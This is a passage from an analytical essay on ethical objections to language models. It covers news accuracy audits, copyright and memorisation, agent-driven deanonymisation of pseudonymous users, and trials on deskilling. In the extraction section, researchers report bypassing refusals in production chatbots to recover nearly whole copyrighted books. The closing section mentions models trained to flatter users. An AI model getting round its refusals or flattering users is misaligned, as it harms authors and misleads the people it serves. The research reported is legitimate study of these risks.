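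The headline figure of 45% counts missing sources as problems, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The judges worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. Their findings may still be right, but a check by people without such an interest would be stronger evidence. The assistants have changed since 2025, but the EBU was still citing that year's figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

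More recently, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* assesses the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented old figures as current, or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied across the whole country. Someone in Scotland who relied on the English rules could miss a benefit they were entitled to.

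Chatbots did worse on rumours. Full Fact (2026) also asked several about fake images and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it published corrections. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but handled context badly in ways that subtly legitimised conspiracy theories, a problem that marking each sentence true or false would not detect.

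### From output to harm

Some people clearly act on false answers, since lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. One in five Britons now uses AI to access news, according to an Ofcom survey reported in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). Few users seem to check what they read. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. But users who don't click don't necessarily believe the answers, and many questions are too trivial for an error to matter.

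Human decision-makers may also be more biased than a model. In a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, cited by Keita and colleagues, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. A company might discriminate less if it replaced such recruiters with a model that showed no gap. In one study of emergency departments, cited by Young and Matthews, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men reporting similar pain.

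However, a biased recruiter affects only one company's applicants, while thousands of employers may use the same model. An applicant it wrongly marks down could be rejected by all of them, with no other recruiter to disagree. The fair comparison for false answers is with whatever the person would otherwise have used, which might be a pharmacist, a search engine or nothing. The EBU study did not include this comparison.

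An audit of a model alone also cannot show how recruiters use its recommendations. They might ignore a biased score, or follow a fair one only when it suits their own prejudices. An employer could test this by giving the recommendations to a randomly chosen group of recruiters and comparing whom they interview with whom the other recruiters interview.

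## Tests of models: use of people's writing and private data

An LLM could be fair and accurate and still depend on writing that its developer had no right to use. Critics often call this theft, but they may be making any of three complaints. For example, a novelist who also posts on a health forum under a false name might object that a company trained its model on her novel without asking or paying her, that the model can reproduce passages of the novel, or that it can help a stranger work out who wrote the forum posts.

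Each complaint can be true without the others. Even if the model never repeated a sentence of the novel, the company would still have used the book without permission. If the novelist had sold the company a licence for training, she could still object if the model reproduced chapters. And a model trained entirely on licensed text might still identify her on the forum.

### Consent and payment

Developers trained LLMs on huge amounts of copyrighted text without asking the authors. Meta, for example, trained its Llama models partly on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Unlike paid data labelers, these authors never agreed to take part. The main facts are not in serious dispute, but people disagree over whether developers wronged the authors.

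Goetze (2024) argues in *AI Art is Theft* that training image generators on artists' work without their consent is theft, and thinks the argument applies to many other AI systems. The argument starts from John Locke's view that people own themselves, and therefore own their labour and what they make with it. Someone who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake has no right to the cake, however much work went into the baking. Likewise, on this view, a developer has no right to a model built from work taken from other people.

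The usual reply is that human writers also learn from what they read. Carne (2025), in *Rage against the machine*, points out that copyright protects writers against copying, not against other people learning from them. Oasis could release songs that sounded like the Beatles, but George Harrison had to pay for copying in "My Sweet Lord". If learning from someone's work without permission were theft, most novelists would be guilty of it. Copying a novel also differs from stealing grain, because the novel's owner still has it.

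This comparison holds for much of what a model takes from its training text. Nobody owns grammar, facts or stock characters, and most of a model's output does not closely resemble any one source. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* accepts that training on a large and varied collection will often be "transformative", meaning it puts the works to a new use. But the Office rejects the comparison with human learning. It argues that an educational purpose would not entitle a student to copy every book in a library, and that readers keep only imperfect impressions of a book, while training involves perfect copies. It also notes that a model can write at superhuman speed and scale.

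A developer can fix part of this by paying for its copies. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude. A writer who objects even to that must have a reason other than piracy, most likely scale and competition. A person who learned from her novels might publish one rival book a year, whereas a model can produce thousands in a day.

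Writers object that their own work helped to build a competitor. Competition alone would not wrong them, any more than a better baker wrongs a rival. American publishers told the Copyright Office that training on written work without payment forces authors to subsidise AI development. But a single novel is a minute part of the training text, and a developer could leave it out without noticeably affecting the model. Each writer's claim to payment is therefore small, even though the developer could not do without writers' work as a whole.

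*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) considers collective or representative consent as a remedy, similar to the way works councils represent employees in some European countries. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes giving copyright holders a new legal right over training on their work.

Goetze answers the comparison by appealing to what artists expect. Artists who put work online expect other artists to learn from it, but had no reason to expect companies to collect it for AI, so the companies should have asked. This argument works well for older text but less well for a story posted today, because most writers now know that companies may train on it. Posting with that knowledge still doesn't amount to consent. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, notes that Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts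 going back to 2007, and that users in many countries have no practical way to opt out. Leaving Instagram is also difficult for an illustrator who finds clients there.

Philosophers have also looked for a reason to restrict how machines learn without restricting how people learn. Bozenhard discusses James McIntyre's suggestion that freedom of thought, which models lack, protects human learning even if authors have strong property rights, though McIntyre doubts that their rights are that strong. Bozenhard prefers the argument that people are responsible for what they borrow. We blame a plagiarist and praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey*, but a model can't deserve blame or praise. Models do differ from apprentices in this way, but that doesn't show that training is wrong, because the company that chose the books can be held responsible for choosing them.

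The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that if training required consent, only companies with large archives of their own, or a deal with such a company, could compete. Someone who objects both to unlicensed training and to the power of a few companies may have to decide which matters more.

### How researchers test for memorisation

Researchers test whether a model has memorised a passage by giving it the start and checking whether it continues word for word. The continuation has to be long, because a model can complete a common phrase such as "once upon a" without having memorised the passage. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

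LLMs choose words partly at random, so one attempt may fail where another succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of producing a passage on each try, the chance that the passage appears at least once in n = 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The other 37% of such batches would miss it. After 300 tries the chance rises to 95%. A low p may be enough for scientific evidence that the passage is in the model, but the finding matters less in practice if an ordinary user would have to ask hundreds of times.

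A sound test also needs a control, text that the model cannot have seen. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tried their method on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated. They counted a passage as memorised only if that chance was at least one in a thousand.

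### Books recovered from models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, for memorisation of 200 books. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the book's first few words, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Passages covering 43% of the book each had at least a 50% chance of being reproduced in a single attempt.

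Models of similar size differed widely in how much they memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for a DeepSeek model and 5.8% for one from Alibaba. The same Llama model had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. A company's claim that memorisation is rare and an author's claim that the model contains her book can therefore both be true.

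Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but these did not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report how much of the same Harry Potter book they recovered in 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did researchers have to bypass refusals? |
|---|---|---|
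| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They are also far from typical, since Ahmed and colleagues tried 11 copyrighted books and most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. All four models are now old, and newer ones may reproduce more text or less.

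Liu and colleagues made the broader claim that three models, after further training, could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as real memorisation but rejects the 85–90% figure because it counts matches as short as five words, and a model can produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having been trained on the book. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported share of the book was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words.

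Cooper co-wrote both of the other studies and so has a stake in how researchers measure memorisation, but the criticism is sound. In Liu and colleagues' own breakdown for books by authors whose work was not used in the further training, 77% of the matched words fell in runs of five to nine words, and only 6% in runs of 50 or more. The evidence of memorisation is much stronger for some books, such as *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's runs of 50 or more words covered 69% of the text.

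The recovered books appear to contradict what companies have said. OpenAI, for example, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". This seems to be true of all but a few books.

The damage to sales is probably small. The near-complete copy from Claude cost about $120 to generate, far more than the paperback. The partial copy from Gemini cost $2.44, but a reader would miss nearly a quarter of the story. A writer can still object that a company has no right to distribute her book, even if she loses no sales. But the heavily memorised books are often famous ones, so most writers can object only to the training. Richard Kadrey sued Meta, for example, but every model that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorised less than 0.4% of his book *Sandman Slim*.

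### Private facts and anonymous authors

A model can memorise a phone number in the same way as a line of a novel. Hagendorff played down this danger by citing a 2022 study of what models could recall from training. More recent studies of what models can infer from text they are given have less reassuring results.

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could often infer Reddit users' location, income and sex from their comments. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent internet access and only pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The agent identified by name, with high precision, users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and participants in an Anthropic interview project. This work would take a human investigator hours. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*,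 report high accuracy in identifying who wrote news articles.

An agent with high precision is usually right when it names someone, but it may name few people. If it named ten people out of a thousand and got nine right, it would have 90% precision but would have identified fewer than 1% of them. Researchers also have to test on people whose identity they can check, and a careful whistleblower may be harder to identify. Even so, Hagendorff's reassurance no longer holds, because it relied on there being no link between pseudonymous writing and a real person, and models can now make that link.

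The writer's posts were public, but the hours of work needed to identify her protected her. Lermen and colleagues call this "practical obscurity" and conclude that it no longer protects pseudonymous users. A defender could say that the agent reveals nothing new, since a determined investigator could already have named her. However, a violent former partner who would never have hired an investigator might use a cheap tool, and even a wrong answer could send him to a stranger's door. As with training on books, people may tolerate an act done slowly by one person that becomes objectionable once a machine makes it fast and cheap.

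LLMs may also help people stay anonymous. Zhang and Zhang found that guided rewriting made authors harder to identify while keeping the meaning of their articles. This protects people who know about the risk before they publish, but does little for someone who posted about an illness ten years ago.

### What US courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original.

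Two federal judges in California applied this test to LLMs in June 2025, and both ruled for the AI companies on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had not proved harm to their market. He suggested that evidence of competing AI-written works flooding the market could count against fair use, and warned that training without permission would often be illegal. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors presented compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

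Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) calls the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because the payment settled claims about how the company obtained the books, not claims about training on them.

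The first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The case concerned 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that the use was not fair, because ROSS hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

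The court also noted that ROSS's system was not generative: it returned passages from existing judgments. An LLM developer can therefore argue that its own use is more transformative. Interest groups disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours broad fair use, criticises the court's reasoning. The decision binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, and the largest cases against LLM developers are in California and New York.

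A final victory for the developers would not resolve the objection about consent. Fair use is use without permission, so a court that finds it has decided only that the company did not need to ask the authors. The doctrine is also meant to encourage new work for the public's benefit. Someone who thinks writers have a right to refuse, whatever the public gains, can accept that the court applied the law correctly and still think the law is wrong.

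People can also disagree about whether an illegal use was wrong. ROSS broke the law, but a critic of high legal fees might think cheaper access to court decisions justified copying some headnotes. A licence does not guarantee that the writer agreed, because someone else often owns the copyright. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes and did not need permission from the editors who had written them.

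## Experiments on users: loss of skill and independent thought

Critics object that using a language model could leave people less able to think and work without it, and that companies, schools and employers have no right to erode abilities people need. This objection would apply even if the developer had paid for all of the model's training text. Researchers have tested whether models erode these abilities by letting people use one and then taking it away.

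### Accepting errors, failing to learn and losing a skill

Over-dependence means relying on a model in a way that leaves the user worse off. The simplest form is accepting the model's mistakes, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) call overreliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite knowing enough to reject it. That programmer has not lost any ability and might catch the same flaw next time.

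Someone can also fail to learn a skill because a model did the exercises. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the research, calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling, the loss of a skill already learned. Most of the experiments below measured a failure to learn, though people often cite them as evidence of deskilling.

A simple measure of overreliance is the share of a model's wrong answers that users accept:

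overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers given

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model 100 tax questions. It gets 10 wrong, and she accepts six of those wrong answers. Her overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 60%. If a newer model gets only two of the questions wrong and she accepts both answers, her rate rises to 100%, even though she accepts fewer wrong answers than before. A higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's errors do more harm.

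Researchers also need to count the right answers that she rejects, since someone who rejected every answer would have a rate of zero and get no benefit from the model. They also need to know how she would have done alone, because if she would have got five of the ten questions wrong anyway, the model may have added only one mistake.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did management consulting tasks. AI improved their work on 18 tasks within its abilities. On one problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, people using AI were 19% less likely to find the right solution than people working without it. Using AI lowered their performance on that problem but did not make them worse consultants.

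### Practising with a model, then working without it

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, which mostly increased in difficulty. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

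The sidebar then disappeared without warning, though the instructions had mentioned that the model would not be available for every problem. Both groups did the last three problems without the model. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment repeated this with some corrections, and the third used reading questions. The AI group did better while it had the model, but worse once it was gone:

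| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without the model (AI group / control) | Skipped without the model (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The measured gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the true effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass this check by using GPT-5's answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, which left a control group that was better at fractions on average.

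In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had the model. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed at the same point as the model. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people solved fewer problems is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they gave up more easily.

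Results also varied with how people used the model. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

Asking for answers may have caused this difference, but participants chose how to use the model. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Having access to the model without using it would not have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and those who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups had similar scores on the screening test, but its three easy problems were a crude measure of ability.

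Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using a model. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before and each use makes the next more tempting. People may also not find out what they are capable of if they never struggle with a problem. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

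Missed practice could explain much of the result. By the final problems, the control group had worked through about a dozen fractions by hand, and in both fraction experiments one of the last three problems was identical to an earlier one. Participants who had asked the AI for answers also did worse than on their own screening test, but that test was easier, so the lower scores don't show that they had lost an ability. *When AI performs, what remains?* adds that a drop in performance right after people lose a tool may reflect motivation or the change in conditions.

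### Pupils and programmers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a longer trial in real maths lessons, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a GPT-4 tutor designed to guide them without simply giving the solution. They then took an exam without AI.

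Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam than the control group, who had only books and notes. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice, but their exam results did not differ significantly from the control group's. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

The tutor gave answers less readily than the ordinary chatbot, but its instructions also included the solution to each problem. The ordinary chatbot had to work out the solution and could get it wrong. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the harm came from getting answers too easily and how much came from wrong answers.

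Both tools would have looked very successful to a teacher who judged them by practice scores. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles, which people solved better with AI than they later did alone.

Adults learning a new skill at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software package none of them had used. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. They had at most 35 minutes for the tasks, and then all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

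The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, a skill engineers need to check a model's code. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the control group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic, which published the trial, sells AI coding tools, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

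The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of working. People who repeatedly had the assistant fix their code averaged 24% on the quiz. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%, but only two people did this, and none of the six groups had more than seven people. The engineers also worked as fast as they could, as instructed, and took the quiz minutes later. Someone who kept using Trio for a month might catch up.

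### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a widely discussed study from the MIT Media Lab, offers weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three sessions and recorded their brain activity as they wrote, using electrodes on the scalp (EEG). A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tool. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

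According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt". The phrase has spread to other fields. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes its use for software teams that lose their shared understanding of a system.

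Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the more usual target of 80%, it would still have needed about 100. They also find that the original paper reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions on different pages, and does not explain how the researchers corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests.

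The meaning of the brain recordings is also uncertain. Stanković and colleagues point out that weaker connectivity may reflect a change in attention or strategy, or lower motivation. The ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some frequency bands. The trouble with recall has an ordinary explanation, since people can't easily quote sentences they did not write.

Surveys in which workers report thinking less critically when they use AI are also limited evidence of lost independence. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that such answers describe people's experience and do not demonstrate a loss of skill. For example, a manager may put less thought into a routine memo to save effort for a harder decision.

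A test of independent thought has to give people something new to reason about without help. Liu and colleagues' reading experiment came closest to this, because participants had to work out how one writer would answer another's argument. The AI group did worse, but the experiment measured this with three multiple-choice questions, which cover very little of what people mean by thinking for themselves.

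### When people learn from a model

Other experiments found that AI help improved learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a maths experiment with 274 people, those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. This result looks much better than the Turkish trial's partly because the control group in that trial had textbooks and notes.

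*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test taken without it. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of it remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

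The best-known workplace evidence comes from a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained most. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during outages, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who never had. The researchers took this as a sign that agents had learned from its suggestions.

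Evidence from outages is less convincing than a randomised trial, and this evidence covers only support work at one firm. The employer also had not asked the agents to learn in the way a school asks pupils to. The agents could ignore the suggestions, and followed only about 38% of them. They also saw how each customer responded. Tsipursky suggests that this feedback may explain why they learned when pupils who copied solutions did not, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

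Several trials found neither much benefit nor much harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what the writers learned. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that people did worse after losing an assistant, and it found modest gains among the less educated. But its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so it did not test whether they could do a new one.

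*When AI performs, what remains?* distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds a skill, and most of these results fit that distinction. A student who asks why a method works still has to apply it, while one who copies the solution does not. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help did not reliably improve performance in later rounds without AI, except among the people who had most often put their own reasoning into words.

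Much of the evidence for this distinction comes from comparing people who chose different ways of using a model, and more able people may choose better ways. Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of the tool provide stronger evidence. The Turkish tutor experiment is one example, although the tutor's more accurate answers may have contributed to the result.

### Designing tools that leave people some of the work

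Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people used a model without restricting it. Their 704 participants practised fractions and then took a test without help. The assistant normally gave guidance and supplied a full answer only if explicitly asked. Some participants also got feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to watch for in their understanding.

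People who received feedback asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for the other participants who had the assistant. They also got about 66% of the test right, compared with 60%. The evidence for both effects is modest, since the researchers used one-sided tests and the usual 95% interval for the improvement in test scores just includes zero. A group with no AI scored 65%, so feedback seems to have prevented a loss without making people better than ordinary practice would have.

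Maier and colleagues also tried awarding ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, but only one if the participant had asked for the solution. This made people use the assistant less, but did not significantly reduce requests for solutions or raise test scores. The scoring may have discouraged useful questions along with the harmful ones.

Access to the assistant without feedback or the special points did no significant harm, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Maier and colleagues suggest this was because participants had to ask for the full answer, which fewer than 40% of this group ever did. Participants had also been told in advance that they would take a test without AI, which gave them a reason to practise. However, the range of plausible effects was wide, so access may still have done some harm.

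Maier and colleagues cite evidence that a chatbot that simply refuses to give answers can discourage weaker students, and that users may get round the restriction. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer learning modes that guide users with questions, but students can switch to the ordinary chatbot. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids" and want developers to train models for users' long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction.

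Knowing that AI help hurts learning may not be enough to stop people from relying on it. In a chess training study described by Knowledge at Wharton, players who could get AI help on demand learned less, and the gap remained weeks after training ended. Students said in interviews that they knew relying on help would hurt their learning, but they used it anyway when a position was difficult. The study concerned help with chess positions, so its results may not apply to chatbots.

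### Doctors and other experienced workers

The evidence most often cited for deskilling comes from doctors in Poland. They used a system that flags adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in live images from a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel). The system was not an LLM. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that all the doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and that they had the system on some days but not others.

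In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a type of growth) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the system.

The study did not assign the system at random. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that such a comparison can document a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients, or from longer-term trends. For example, if doctors tended to use the system for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The same paper proposes introducing a tool to teams in random order and periodically testing them without it.

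Three months also seems a short time to forget skills learned over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have become less careful, and the researchers suggest that using such tools can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working alone. A missed growth harms the patient either way, but a hospital would need different remedies for inattention and lost ability. Whether patients are worse off overall depends on how many extra growths doctors find with the system and how often they work without it.

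Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is better evidence that experienced workers can lose skills, but the system did not use AI. In a recent survey Lenharo cites, 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their worry is a good reason to test for the effect, but it does not show that they have lost any skills.

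### What short trials cannot show

The randomised trials of LLMs described here lasted from minutes to a few sessions, and the longest follow-up was a week. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the model, and say they don't know whether the effect would last even hours. With repeated use, small losses might add up until someone could no longer do the work. People might also learn when to ask for an explanation and when to work alone. A short trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, or show how quickly someone could relearn what they had lost.

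Records of what people do over several years are also useful, though they are weaker evidence of cause than experiments. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. But students and courses also changed in other ways over those years, which included a pandemic.

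*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement. This was not true of users linked to the teams for two major international contests. Elite programmers may use AI to support their practice rather than replace it, or they may have had more skill and motivation to begin with.

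*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or between shorter and longer periods of use. This is some evidence that trials of older models are still relevant, but it does not prove that the effects are equal.

### The calculator reply

A common reply is that calculators also made people worse at mental arithmetic, and few adults regret it. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing a narrow skill to a reliable tool may matter little. They think LLMs are different because these models can weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, and are not reliable enough to replace them. The reliability argument weakens as models improve, but even with a more accurate model, people need judgement to decide which questions to ask and whether to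 accept the answers.

Discussing their own experiments, Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a calculator can add fractions, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. This argument is about when people should use a tool, because a beginner who leaves fractions to a machine loses the chance to learn what comes next, while someone who has mastered them does not. It supports teaching some things without AI, but gives much less reason to forbid an experienced accountant to use it.

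Losing a skill can be a fair exchange when the person understands what they are giving up, gains something they value more and can count on having the tool when they need it. An office worker who forgets how to write spreadsheet formulas but gets home an hour earlier has no obvious complaint. People who accept the duty to oneself that Aylsworth and Castro defend would still object to handing over some kinds of thinking, even by choice.

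The exchange is less fair when one party benefits and another is harmed. A hospital that saves money by letting its doctors' skills decline puts patients at risk if the system fails. An employer that tells junior engineers to work as fast as possible gets the code, but the engineers may miss the experience they need for their next job. Even if they agreed to use the tool, those who fear losing their jobs are not in a good position to refuse.

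Children have an even stronger complaint, because they cannot yet judge which abilities they will need and a school may require them to use the software. Maier and colleagues note that pupils in the Turkish trial who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that their later performance had suffered. A school that knows this and still provides such a chatbot for practice, without checking what pupils can do alone, fails in its duty to teach them.

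The chess players are a harder case, because they knew that accepting help would hurt their learning and accepted it anyway. A company that sells a program for winning games does not wrong a customer who would rather win than learn. But a company that sells chess lessons has promised to teach, and it breaks that promise if it knows that its help button stops people learning and leaves the design unchanged.

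## Experiments on users: flattery, persuasion and uniformity

A model can change what people believe, do or write without harming their abilities. Critics object that chatbots flatter users into misjudging their own conduct, give whoever controls them power over public opinion, and make everyone's writing and ideas alike. Randomised trials have tested all three objections.

### When influence is manipulation

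Influence becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing someone's judgement instead of giving them reasons they can assess. A doctor who changes a patient's mind by explaining the risks of an operation isn't manipulating them. Secrecy is a strong warning sign of manipulation, since people can't weigh an influence they don't know about. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation must be hidden, but that seems too narrow, because people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway.

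Manipulation can wrong people even when it leaves them no worse off, such as a customer flattered into buying a suitable car. Many accounts of manipulation require an intention to influence, which a model may lack. The objection then applies to the developer, who may have wanted only to satisfy users. That excuse becomes weak once the developer knows that its training produces flattery and keeps the flattery because users return.

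### Why training on approval rewards agreement

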